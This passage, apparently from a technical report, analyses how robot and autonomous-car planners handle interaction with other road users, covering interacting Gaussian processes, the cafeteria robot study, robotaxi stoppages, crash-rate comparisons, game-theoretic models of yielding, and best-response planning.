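where *d* is the distance between the two at that moment. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. The parameter *h* controls how quickly it rises with distance. In the thesis, Trautman set *h* to the closest distance at which two pedestrians passed each other, and α between 0.9 and 0.99.

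To navigate, the robot finds the most probable combination of its own path and other people's paths, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the search with new measurements. The search can therefore adjust the people's predicted paths as well as the robot's.

The 8-metre gap shows how this opens a path. If the independent forecast for the driver behind has a standard deviation of 1.25 metres, dropping back by 2.5 metres is a departure of two standard deviations, which reduces the probability density to 0.135 of its peak. Waiting does not lead to the ego vehicle's destination, so assume it departs from that vehicle's own forecast by three standard deviations, which gives a factor of 0.011. A near-collision lasting two time steps has an interaction factor of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

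| Joint future | Ego vehicle's forecast | Other driver's forecast | Interaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes, driver keeps speed | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Ego vehicle goes, driver drops back | 1 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Ego vehicle waits, driver keeps speed | 0.011 | 1 | 1 | 0.011 |

In the most probable future, the ego vehicle goes and the driver drops back. With separate forecasts, the planner would have waited, because it would have assumed that the driver would follow their most likely path and keep their speed regardless of what the ego vehicle did.

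The measurements can still outweigh this expectation of cooperation. If the driver keeps closing up and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5 metres, dropping back by 2.5 metres becomes a five-standard-deviation departure. Its factor falls to about 4 in a million, and waiting becomes the most probable future.

Trautman considered a simpler model that would forecast how people respond to each path the robot might take. Trautman rejected it in the thesis, arguing that it would assume everyone gives way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The same objection applies to planners that optimise their influence on other drivers.

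The joint model has a related weakness. It picks the most probable future without weighing how bad each outcome would be, so a crash is penalised only for being improbable. How boldly the robot moves depends on α, *h* and the width of each forecast. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) later argued that a free parameter such as *h* builds in an unjustified assumption about how far people will compromise. They proposed an interaction term calculated only from the individual forecasts. They also described forecast width, their own measure of willingness to compromise, as impoverished. A wide forecast may mean that a person is flexible or that the robot knows little about them.

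### The cafeteria study

In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A chest-high wheeled robot, wearing a sun hat to make it noticeable, had to cross 6 metres of floor between serving stations. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, who followed no script. The team completed 488 runs over about three months, in crowds of up to nearly 1 person per square metre.

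They compared five navigation methods:

- a non-cooperative planner, which forecast each person separately and then planned around the forecasts
- interacting Gaussian processes with one known destination per person
- a version that allowed for several possible destinations
- a reactive planner that drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed
- remote control by a human operator

An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted those runs as unsafe. The table gives the published rates. Its last column uses the published counts to calculate the rate each planner would have had with the same mix of crowd densities as the non-cooperative planner.

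| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting, one destination | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Interacting, several destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best interacting one. Adjusting for crowd density reduces this to about twice as often, because the interacting planners did more of their runs in thin crowds. The advantage is still large, but the adjustment relies on few runs at the highest densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the version with several destinations had only five runs, and all of them were unsafe. It crossed the floor at close to the human operators' speed at most densities, but the operators never needed an emergency stop.

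The non-cooperative planner found no safe way through the middle of the crowd, so it usually crept along the walls rather than stopping. It failed there because the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. Trautman and colleagues regard these detours as a form of freezing. The interacting planners drove towards people, who then made room.

The reactive planner did stop. It forecast people's positions half a second ahead, considered six speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s, and chose the fastest that it counted as safe. It was never unsafe, but it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. In denser crowds it waited until enough people had left, partly because it could not steer around anyone.

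Later work found freezing in learned planners too. When Trautman and Patel trained a reinforcement-learning planner in a simulated corridor with a dense crowd, 71 per cent of its test paths were more than a quarter longer than a human's. When they trained it with a sparse crowd instead, it came too close to people in 21 per cent of runs. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still lists freezing as a frequent problem for reinforcement-learning planners in crowds. One remedy it describes is to treat collision risk as a soft penalty instead of a strict limit.

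### From a slow robot to a car

If other people's paths are fixed and fill the space, better forecasts will not open a free path, whether in a cafeteria or a traffic lane. Human drivers also make room for one another, so a planner that rules this out misses manoeuvres that people use every day.

The safety results do not carry over to cars. The cafeteria robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s and could stop within half a second, after about 8 centimetres. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. The robot could approach somebody, find that they were not going to move, and turn away at almost no risk, but a car that is already halfway into a lane when it finds that another driver will not yield may have no safe way back. An emergency stop in 19 per cent of runs would also be unacceptable on a road.

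Making room is also harder in a lane. A pedestrian can step aside in any direction, while a merging car depends mainly on the driver behind the gap. The joint model also treats the robot and the people as equals, which suits a cafeteria but not a ramp, where traffic in the main lane has priority. A designer could represent this priority with a narrower forecast for the main-lane driver, so that the model predicts less compromise from that driver, but the cafeteria data are not enough to determine how much narrower it should be.

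Simulations can replace some of the missing evidence, but they tend to make bold planners look safer than they are. According to Trautman and Patel, one version of the interacting model had no collisions in a pedestrian simulator but came too close to people in 17 per cent of runs through a recorded crowd. They attribute this to simulated people who get out of the way too readily. Recorded crowds have the opposite fault, because the people in them never respond to the planner.

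A more recent paper, *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the forecast in simulated car traffic. It compares several planners that use the same learned forecasting model and optimiser. One planner received a single forecast, as in predict-then-plan. The paper's own planner received a new set of forecasts for each group of similar candidate plans and updated the forecasts' probabilities as each imagined future unfolded.

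| Task | Predict-then-plan | Forecast depends on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed merges into the adjacent lane | 37.5% | 75% |
| Average time for the on-ramp merge | 11.5 s | 8.3 s |
| Deadlocks in the unprotected left turn | 15% | 5% |

The direction of the difference fits the 2010 argument, but each task had only 20 runs, so the deadlock figures amount to three runs against one. Dropping the fixed forecast was also not enough by itself. A version that responded to the candidate plan but kept the probabilities of the different futures fixed deadlocked in 30 per cent of left turns, twice as often as predict-then-plan. On the ramp, the simpler planners of this kind collided in 15 to 25 per cent of runs, against 10 per cent for predict-then-plan, because they overestimated how readily others would yield.

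### Perfect forecasts in current planners

In the 2025 study that added lane changes to the list of candidates, Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that can take other drivers' responses into account got almost no benefit from even a perfect forecast of those responses.

The study tested three published planners that combine prediction and planning. DTPP builds a tree of possible ego trajectories and forecasts how others will respond to each branch. GameFormer refines everyone's trajectories together over several rounds. DIPP forecasts the traffic and then adjusts an initial plan with an optimiser. The study also tested GameFormer and DIPP combined. Each planner drove with its own forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none.

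The tests used two sets of scenes from nuPlan. Val14 has 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes with little interaction, and interPlan has the 80 difficult ones. The scores below are out of 100 and come from simulations where the other cars followed the IDM and so could react to the ego vehicle.

| Planner | Val14: own / perfect / none | interPlan: own / perfect / none |
|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 / 64.0 / 54.8 | 37.3 / 25.1 / 21.7 |
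| GameFormer | 35.0 / 34.8 / 26.7 | 4.1 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 / 81.2 / 51.1 | 21.3 / 19.0 / 13.2 |
| DIPP | 77.7 / 79.0 / 56.9 | 21.3 / 12.9 / 13.1 |

Forecasts matter on Val14, where removing them lowered every planner's score by at least 8 points. But perfect forecasts never raised a score by more than 1.4 points, and on interPlan all four planners scored lower with perfect forecasts than with their own. In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when it had a perfect forecast but avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate one.

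Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that current planners make poor use of the forecasts they get and often have no good manoeuvre to choose. Trautman and Krause described a different failure. They argued that even a perfect forecast of fixed paths may contain no way through. Part of the problem may also be that a cost function trained alongside flawed forecasts need not suit perfect ones. On interPlan, DTPP had fewer collisions with perfect forecasts, but its total score fell by 12 points. It must therefore have lost more on other parts of the score, which include progress and lane changes towards the goal, than it gained from avoiding collisions.

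The simulated traffic limits what the test can show about merging. An IDM driver responds to the vehicle ahead and does not open a gap for a car still in the next lane. Even a perfect forecast of such drivers therefore contains few cases of them making room, which a human driver would use to merge.

PDM-Closed could not be tested with perfect forecasts in reactive traffic, because it needs a forecast before it chooses a trajectory, and the true future depends on that choice. In replayed traffic, where the future is fixed, a perfect forecast raised its Val14 score only from 92.8 to 93.8. Adding lane changes to its candidate trajectories, with the forecast unchanged, raised its interPlan score by about 22 points.

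## What does habitual yielding cost on the road?

Habitual yielding delays passengers and the traffic behind them, which is the drawback easiest to show. Hesitation also confuses people trying to work out whether the car will move. But crash records do not show that other drivers rear-end automated cars more often than they rear-end one another, and there is little evidence so far that people take advantage of cars that yield. In many of the best-known cases of driverless taxis blocking a street, the cars probably weren't yielding.

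### Why is the car standing still?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, that stands still in the road may be yielding, may have broken down, or may have made a fallback stop because its software could not interpret the scene or was waiting for a person to confirm a decision. Passers-by can't easily tell which, but each cause needs a different remedy. The break-even rule and the fixed forecast explain yielding, and changing the collision weight would not fix a breakdown.

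Dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic after a firework display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that the cars that ran out of power blocked traffic. These cars had broken down, although the congestion came first.

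The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights and caused fallback stops, and Waymo took its cars off the road. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, attributes this to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo gave a narrower explanation at the time. It said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did so at once that some answers came late. The length of those cars' stops therefore depended partly on how many staff were free to answer, which is not a term in any planner's utility.

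A December 2025 case also looks like a fallback stop. Two Waymos touched on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, a third stopped facing the other way, and InsideEVs reports that all three stayed there. Older examples include cars that stopped in fog in 2023.

Other cases are harder to classify. A driver whose video appeared on 20 May 2026 described two Waymos that stayed still through ten green lights. Motor1 reports that the driver was stuck for 50 minutes and called the emergency services. A yielding car would probably have found a chance to go in that time, so a fallback stop or a breakdown is more likely. Either is also the more likely explanation for an incident in January 2023 involving six cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to a post reproduced in Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), the cars stood at an intersection for 20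 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road.

The most serious reports concern emergency services. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses, and Motor1 mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance crew in March 2026. The blocked ambulance counts against yielding only if the car was waiting for someone else to go first.

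Such reports also don't show how often long stops happen. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, and a handful of videos can't show what share of those rides included one.

### How a stop becomes a wrong signal

Ordinary yielding rarely makes the news because it lasts only seconds. The best-known study of it is *The Halting Problem* (2023), in which Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars.

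The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street, where there is no crossing. When an automated car approaches and slows down, the two adults wave it on. The car stops next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross, but the car starts to move and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises.

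Each movement in this scene also works as a message. By slowing down, the car appears to offer the family the road, and they decline by waving. The car then stops, which looks like a more definite offer. After some hesitation the family accepts, but the car then withdraws the offer. A human driver would probably have driven on at the wave or, having stopped, waited until the family was across.

The planner may have intended no message at all. If it forecast the family from their positions and speeds alone, it had good reason to stop for four people at the edge of the road. After 11 seconds it had equally good reason to predict that people who had stood still for so long would go on standing still. Both decisions could follow from a sensible utility and still produce the near miss, because the car's own stop changed what the family did next. A forecast that ignores the ego vehicle can't represent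 that. (The video doesn't reveal what the software calculated, so this is only one possible explanation.)

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, points out that a movement can change its meaning if it comes even a second later, for example because it now follows another person's move instead of pre-empting it. A car that edges forward before anyone else moves is claiming a turn, but if it does so just after another driver has started, it is challenging that driver.

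Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes more recent work by Brown and colleagues, who filmed automated cars at four-way stops in the United States. The cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and then stop again.

Hesitant cars get caught in this loop because they take longer to break a tie. Suppose two cars face each other at a four-way stop, and in each second each of them starts with probability *p*. The tie breaks when exactly one starts, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This takes 2 seconds on average if *p* is 0.5 and 5.6 seconds if *p* is 0.1. Two copies of the same planner with the same fixed waiting time would do even worse, because they would start together every time until some small difference broke the tie.

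Hannah Pelikan, who works on the same project and films automated shuttle buses, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If other people have made room for the car, she argues, stopping to show uncertainty creates a new problem for them. The car should accelerate promptly instead. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) lists five elements designers could use to make a car's intentions readable: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

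Brown also writes that the cars in the recordings most often responded to unusual situations by halting. Some of the triggers were minor, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. Halting for the cone is a fallback stop and halting for the slow driver is yielding, so the "halting" in the paper's title covers both. The researchers studied selected scenes and did not count how often they occurred, and people may be more likely to upload eventful videos. The study shows how stops went wrong with software from 2023 and earlier, but not how often. The 2026 account suggests that cars with later software still hesitate at four-way stops, but it doesn't give a frequency either.

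### Delay for the passengers and for everyone behind

Trip times are an unreliable measure of excessive caution because they often depend more on the route than on the driving style. Curry reports that riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that robotaxis took longer than ordinary taxis to cross the city. Waymo did not yet have approval to use freeways, so its cars were taking slower roads regardless of how assertively they drove.

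Waymo's robotaxis are again avoiding freeways, so a comparison of trip times made now would mostly measure the extra time that takes. The company stopped using freeways for a time in mid-2026 after incidents in construction zones. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California regulators banned the company's robotaxis from freeways and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

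Single episodes are easier to interpret. A regular rider in San Francisco once spent several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it, as Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* relates in an excerpt from The Wall Street Journal. A human driver would probably have pulled out around the obstacle. Whether the planner did not list that manoeuvre or listed it and scored it too low, the passenger lost the same few minutes. (Waymo has since made its cars more assertive, partly because passive cars disrupted other traffic.)

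The traffic behind can lose far more time than the passenger does. Take the ramp again, and suppose that the ego vehicle waits 50 seconds at its end while another car arrives behind it every 10 seconds. Once the ego vehicle has gone, the others merge at one every 5 seconds. The queue grows to 5 cars and needs another 50 seconds to clear. Together, the drivers behind lose about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \text{ cars} \times 100 \text{ s} = 250 \text{ seconds}$$

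If the ego vehicle waits only 25 seconds, the queue reaches half that length and lasts half as long, so the total delay falls to about 62 seconds. The delay to others therefore grows with the square of the wait. A rare long wait delays others much more than several short ones that add up to the same time, and an average waiting time does not show this difference.

The generic utility from the start of the report has no term for that loss. With the 50-second wait, a planner that counted everybody's time equally would use a waiting penalty of 300 instead of 50. If the penalty for a conflict is 1,000, the break-even threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.70. The same principle would also require the planner to count the danger and braking that going imposes on drivers in the main lane, so 0.70 isn't necessarily the right threshold.

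The calculation applies where cars can't get past. On a road with a second lane, most drivers would go around, and on a quiet road few would be delayed. The calculation also assumes that the other drivers merge easily once the ego vehicle has gone. In dense traffic they might not, and then the ego vehicle would have caused only part of the queue.

### Do other drivers run into cars that hesitate?

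If a car stops where the driver behind expects it to go, that driver may hit it. Early crash reports seemed to confirm this. Favarò and colleagues (2017) studied reports from California between 2014 and 2017 and found that in most crashes another driver rear-ended the automated car, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an earlier finding that automated cars were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than in conventional mode. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), 140 of 322 crashes involving automated cars were rear-end collisions in which the vehicle in front had stopped or was slowing down.

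The share of a car's crashes that are rear-end collisions depends on how many other crashes it has. A car that seldom causes crashes will appear mostly in crashes that other people cause, so rear-end collisions can make up a large share of its record even if they are rare per mile.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways for both. They read the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then divided Waymo's crashes by its roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for this calculation.

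| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |

The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Being hit from behind made up 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 11 per cent of the human drivers', but Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile. The data include only 13 crashes, so they don't quite rule out equal rates, but they make a large increase unlikely.

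These figures don't show that hesitation is harmless. If Waymo's rate of being hit from behind had been 68 per cent below the human rate, as its overall crash rate was, there would have been about 7 such crashes instead of 13. Hesitation could account for the difference, but so could the fact that a car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting something in front of it.

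The two groups may also have driven on different kinds of road. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. No figures exist for the miles each group drove at each speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for any difference. Slow city streets have more junctions where a car can be hit, but the impacts are gentler and people report fewer of them to the police, so the bias could run in either direction.

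The filter for severity matters most here because it removes crashes such as a low-speed bump from a driver who expected the car ahead to go. Across all operators, the automated car was stationary before 429 of the 736 crashes in the sample, and the researchers judged only 14 per cent of those serious enough for a possible police report, compared with 43 per cent of crashes at 11 to 24 mph. The filter is necessary because human drivers seldom report their minor crashes, but it makes the result weak evidence on whether hesitation causes such crashes.

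Legal fault is also an unreliable guide to what caused a crash, because the law often blames the driver behind even if the car in front stopped for no good reason. Teoh and colleagues made their own judgement of who mainly contributed. Among the 53 more serious front-to-rear crashes across all operators, the automated car was the striking vehicle in about 6 per cent but the likely or possible main contributor in 13 per cent. In about four crashes, then, the automated car may have been mainly responsible even though it was the one struck. These are the closest the data come to showing crashes caused by unexpected braking or stopping.

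Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a measure that needs no mileage data and so covers every operator that files reports. For rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang divided the number in which the automated car hit another vehicle by the number in which another vehicle hit it. The ratio was 0.121, or about one to eight. For human drivers it is 1, since every such crash between two of them involves one driver who hits and one who is hit.

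The imbalance in this ratio could arise because automated cars rarely hit others or because others often hit them. The rates in the table show that the first explanation is correct, at least for Waymo. Its cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers do, and other drivers also hit them less often.

Jang considered whether abrupt braking by automated cars might be leading to rear-end crashes, and found no sign of it, because the automated cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of these crashes and human-driven cars in 65 per cent. This is weak evidence, since a driver surprised by hard braking will often hit a car that is still slowing down, which would lower the stationary share. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65 per cent of the time and the human-driven car only 6 per cent. This could be because the automated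 car waits while others squeeze past, or because it notices the danger and stops before the other vehicle reaches it.

### The game of chicken

Habitual yielding could have a further drawback if other people learned to count on it. Game theorists model this kind of conflict as a game of chicken, in which two road users want the same space, each prefers to go first, and the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. The table gives each outcome in seconds of delay, first for the automated car and then for a human driver.

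| | Human goes | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 5 |
| **Car yields** | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. This game has three. In the first, the car goes and the human yields, and in the second they do the reverse. In the third, mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make going and yielding equally good for the other.

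Let *C*<sub>car</sub> be the car's cost of a crash, *d*<sub>car</sub> its cost of yielding, and *p*<sub>human</sub> the probability that the human goes. The car is indifferent when

$$p_\text{human}\, C_\text{car} = d_\text{car} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_\text{human} = \frac{d_\text{car}}{C_\text{car}}$$

With the costs in the table, the human goes 1 time in 200 and gives way the rest of the time. By the break-even rule, going and waiting then have the same expected cost for the car.

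If the car's crash penalty is raised tenfold to 10,000, the human goes only 1 time in 2,000 in the mixed equilibrium. The car goes as often as before, because its probability depends on the human's payoffs. The human therefore pushes in less when the car is more cautious, which is the opposite of the usual claim that people will bully automated cars because the cars try so hard to avoid a crash.

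The result is correct, but the mixed equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour. The human's own costs have not changed, so the human has no particular reason to become more careful. The equilibrium is also unstable. If the human goes 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 200, the car does best to yield every time. Once the human notices this, the human does best to go every time, which leads to the equilibrium in which the car always yields.

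The exploitation argument depends on the equilibrium in which the human goes and the car yields. The human saves 5 seconds and risks nothing, and the car can't do better because its only alternative is a crash. This requires the human to know that the car will yield, so people can't exploit a very cautious car if they can't tell it apart from the rest of the traffic.

The car's crash cost does help determine which equilibrium people are likely to reach. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance criterion favours the equilibrium with the larger product of the two sides' losses from departing from it. In this game, the criterion selects the equilibrium in which the side with the higher ratio of crash cost to delay cost yields. That side is the car whenever *C*<sub>car</sub>/*d*<sub>car</sub> is greater than *C*<sub>human</sub>/*d*<sub>human</sub>. The usual claim is therefore defensible as an account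 of which equilibrium emerges, but not of behaviour within the mixed equilibrium.

The best-known version of the argument is Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which applies game theory to crosswalks. Millard-Ball reasoned that because automated cars will be risk-averse, pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity, and the cars will be slow in cities. Millard-Ball also saw a benefit, since streets where people can cross freely would suit neighbourhoods designed around walking. At crosswalks where pedestrians already have priority, much of this "exploitation" would be people using a right that drivers now often ignore.

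In a real encounter, both road users have several chances to give way. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* as a game called sequential chicken. Two road users approach the same point in steps, and at each step both choose between a faster and a slower speed. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last step before a collision.

In a simplified two-step version, the last step is the game in the table, whose mixed equilibrium has an expected cost of 5 for each side. Suppose that easing off one step earlier has a cost of only 3. If both sides keep going at that point, they reach the last step without crashing, and each faces an expected cost of 5. Each side therefore keeps going with probability 0.6, compared with 0.005 at the last step. Both keep going 36 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of a crash is 0.36 ×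 0.005², or about 9 in a million. Most of the contest takes place while it is still safe, so a car that brakes at the first sign of a conflict gives up its turn when keeping its speed a little longer would have carried hardly any risk.

Fox and colleagues concluded that some small probability of a collision has to remain, because if the car is certain to yield, pedestrians who know this will always go first and the car will make no progress. In the one-step game, the human yields if the car goes more than 1 time in 200 regardless of what the human does. But no designer could defend a rule that deliberately causes a crash in a fraction of encounters.

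A harmless delay can also deter drivers from pushing in. If pushing in sometimes leads to a standoff that wastes 10 seconds, it stops being worthwhile once this happens more than half the time. The autonomous car would have to resist far more often than if the penalty were a crash, but it could stop safely each time. A robotaxi's cameras may also record a driver who cuts in front of it, and a fine would discourage this without endangering anyone.

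### Do people exploit cars that yield?

The exploiting equilibrium can appear on real streets only if people recognise automated cars, expect them to yield, and care enough about saving a few seconds to take advantage of this. People can recognise robotaxis by their conspicuous sensors, but there is little evidence for the other two conditions.

Soni and Fox's experiment with volunteers on foot comes closest to a direct test, but their vehicle moved too slowly to show how boldly people would step in front of a car at traffic speed.

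A car that always yields to a nearby person lets that person control when it can leave. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes hitting the windows of a stopped Waymo and threatening its three passengers, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026). The car would not drive towards him while he was in its way, and it left only once he had moved far enough away. He was not trying to save time, however, so the incident is better evidence of a danger to passengers than of drivers and pedestrians learning to go first.

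Crash statistics can't show whether drivers exploit robotaxis' tendency to yield. If drivers habitually cut in front of robotaxis and the robotaxis always braked in time, delays and hard braking would increase but the crash count would stay low. Waymo's rate of T-bone and angle crashes was 61 per cent lower than that of human drivers, which is equally consistent with drivers habitually cutting in and with nobody cutting in at all.

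A useful field test would film the same junction over many months and compare the gaps that drivers and pedestrians accept in front of recognisable robotaxis with those they accept in front of ordinary cars. If people were learning to exploit the robotaxis, they would accept shorter gaps in front of them, and the difference would grow with experience. A difference that was constant from the first day would suggest another cause, such as the robotaxis approaching more slowly. The test would also have to record software updates, because a person who has learned that these cars always stop is in danger when a new version no longer does.

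## What changes when the planner expects other drivers to react?

A planner that expects the driver behind to brake can take a gap that a predict-then-plan design would reject. Whether it becomes more assertive depends on who it assumes will adapt. A planner that assumes others will adapt to the ego vehicle tends to go, sometimes when nobody is going to make room, while one that assumes the ego vehicle must adapt to others tends to wait. Two cars that both make the second assumption can bring each other to a stop.

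### Planning around a best response

The best-known planner of the first kind comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They model a human driver who sees the ego vehicle's plan and chooses the best response to it. The ego vehicle calculates that response for each plan it considers, then picks the plan that turns out best for itself:

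$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\bigr)$$

Here *u*<sub>R</sub> is the ego vehicle's sequence of steering and acceleration commands, *u*<sub>H</sub> is the human's, and *R*<sub>R</sub> and *R*<sub>H</sub> are their rewards over the next few seconds. The human's reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward weights that best explain recorded driving.

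Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains why the planner models the human as only responding to the ego vehicle, without trying to influence it in turn. A full game, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, takes too long to solve, and people don't appear to solve such games in everyday driving.

The planner improves its plan step by step, by calculating how a small change in its commands would change its reward:

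$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the change. The second is the effect that comes through the other driver, and a predict-then-plan design in effect sets it to zero. To calculate it, Sadigh uses the fact that at the best response, no small change in *u*<sub>H</sub> would raise the human's reward. This must stay true as *u*<sub>R</sub> changes, which gives

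$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

Suppose, for example, that the ego vehicle moves over and leaves the driver behind *x* metres short of the gap they would like. The driver drops back by *y* metres, and their reward is −*y*² − 3(*x* − *y*)², where the first term represents the nuisance of slowing down and the second the discomfort of following too closely. The second derivative with respect to *y* is −8 and the mixed derivative is 6, so the formula gives 6/8 = 0.75. For every extra metre the ego vehicle takes, the planner expects the driver to drop back another 75 centimetres.

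The method makes the strong assumption that the other driver knows and responds to the ego vehicle's whole plan, including the parts it has not yet carried out. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that the horizon is short enough for people to guess roughly what a car is about to do. But if the ego vehicle plans to move over in two seconds, the modelled driver may slow down now, while a real driver might wait for the car to move. At a speed difference of 3 m/s, a reaction one second later than planned shortens the gap by 3 metres.

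### The lane change, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into the next lane, where another car is travelling at the same speed, 10 metres behind it. The planner requires 15 metres of clear road behind the ego vehicle within 3 seconds of moving over. The ego vehicle can merge ahead of the other car, or slow down and merge behind it, which takes 4 seconds longer. As before, the planner treats a conflict as equivalent to a 1,000-second delay.

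| Forecast | Cost of merging ahead | Cost of merging behind | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other car keeps its speed | 1,000 (the gap stays at 10 m) | 4 | behind |
| The driver brakes at 1.1 m/s² for three seconds | 0 (the gap grows to 15 m) | 4 | ahead |

Both rows use the same weights, horizon and manoeuvres, and only the forecast differs. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast in simulated trajectories. The planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the one that expects the human to brake merges ahead.

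By the break-even rule, merging ahead is worthwhile here only if the driver gives way with a probability above 0.996. The best-response planner calculates what the modelled driver would do and treats the result as certain instead of estimating that probability. It sets *q* to 1 if braking gives the driver the higher reward and to 0 if holding speed does. Merging ahead on this basis is therefore worthwhile only if the driver model is right in more than 99.6 per cent of such encounters. The ego vehicle's reward also includes no penalty for making the other driver brake, unless the designer adds a courtesy term.

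A planner of this kind can also use its influence to yield. In one of Sadigh and colleagues' scenarios, the ego vehicle reverses slightly at a four-way stop so that the human goes first. The planner found that reversing made going first the human's best response, although nobody had programmed it as a signal.

### What the user study tested

Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the other condition, it was also rewarded for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

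| Intended effect | What the automated car did | Result compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the human down | Moved in front of them | Lower squared speed, *F*(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Move the human left or right | Blocked two lanes | Shift in the intended direction, *F*(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Let the human cross first | Reversed at the intersection | More people crossed first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

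All three differences were far larger than chance would explain (*p* < 0.0001). The drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

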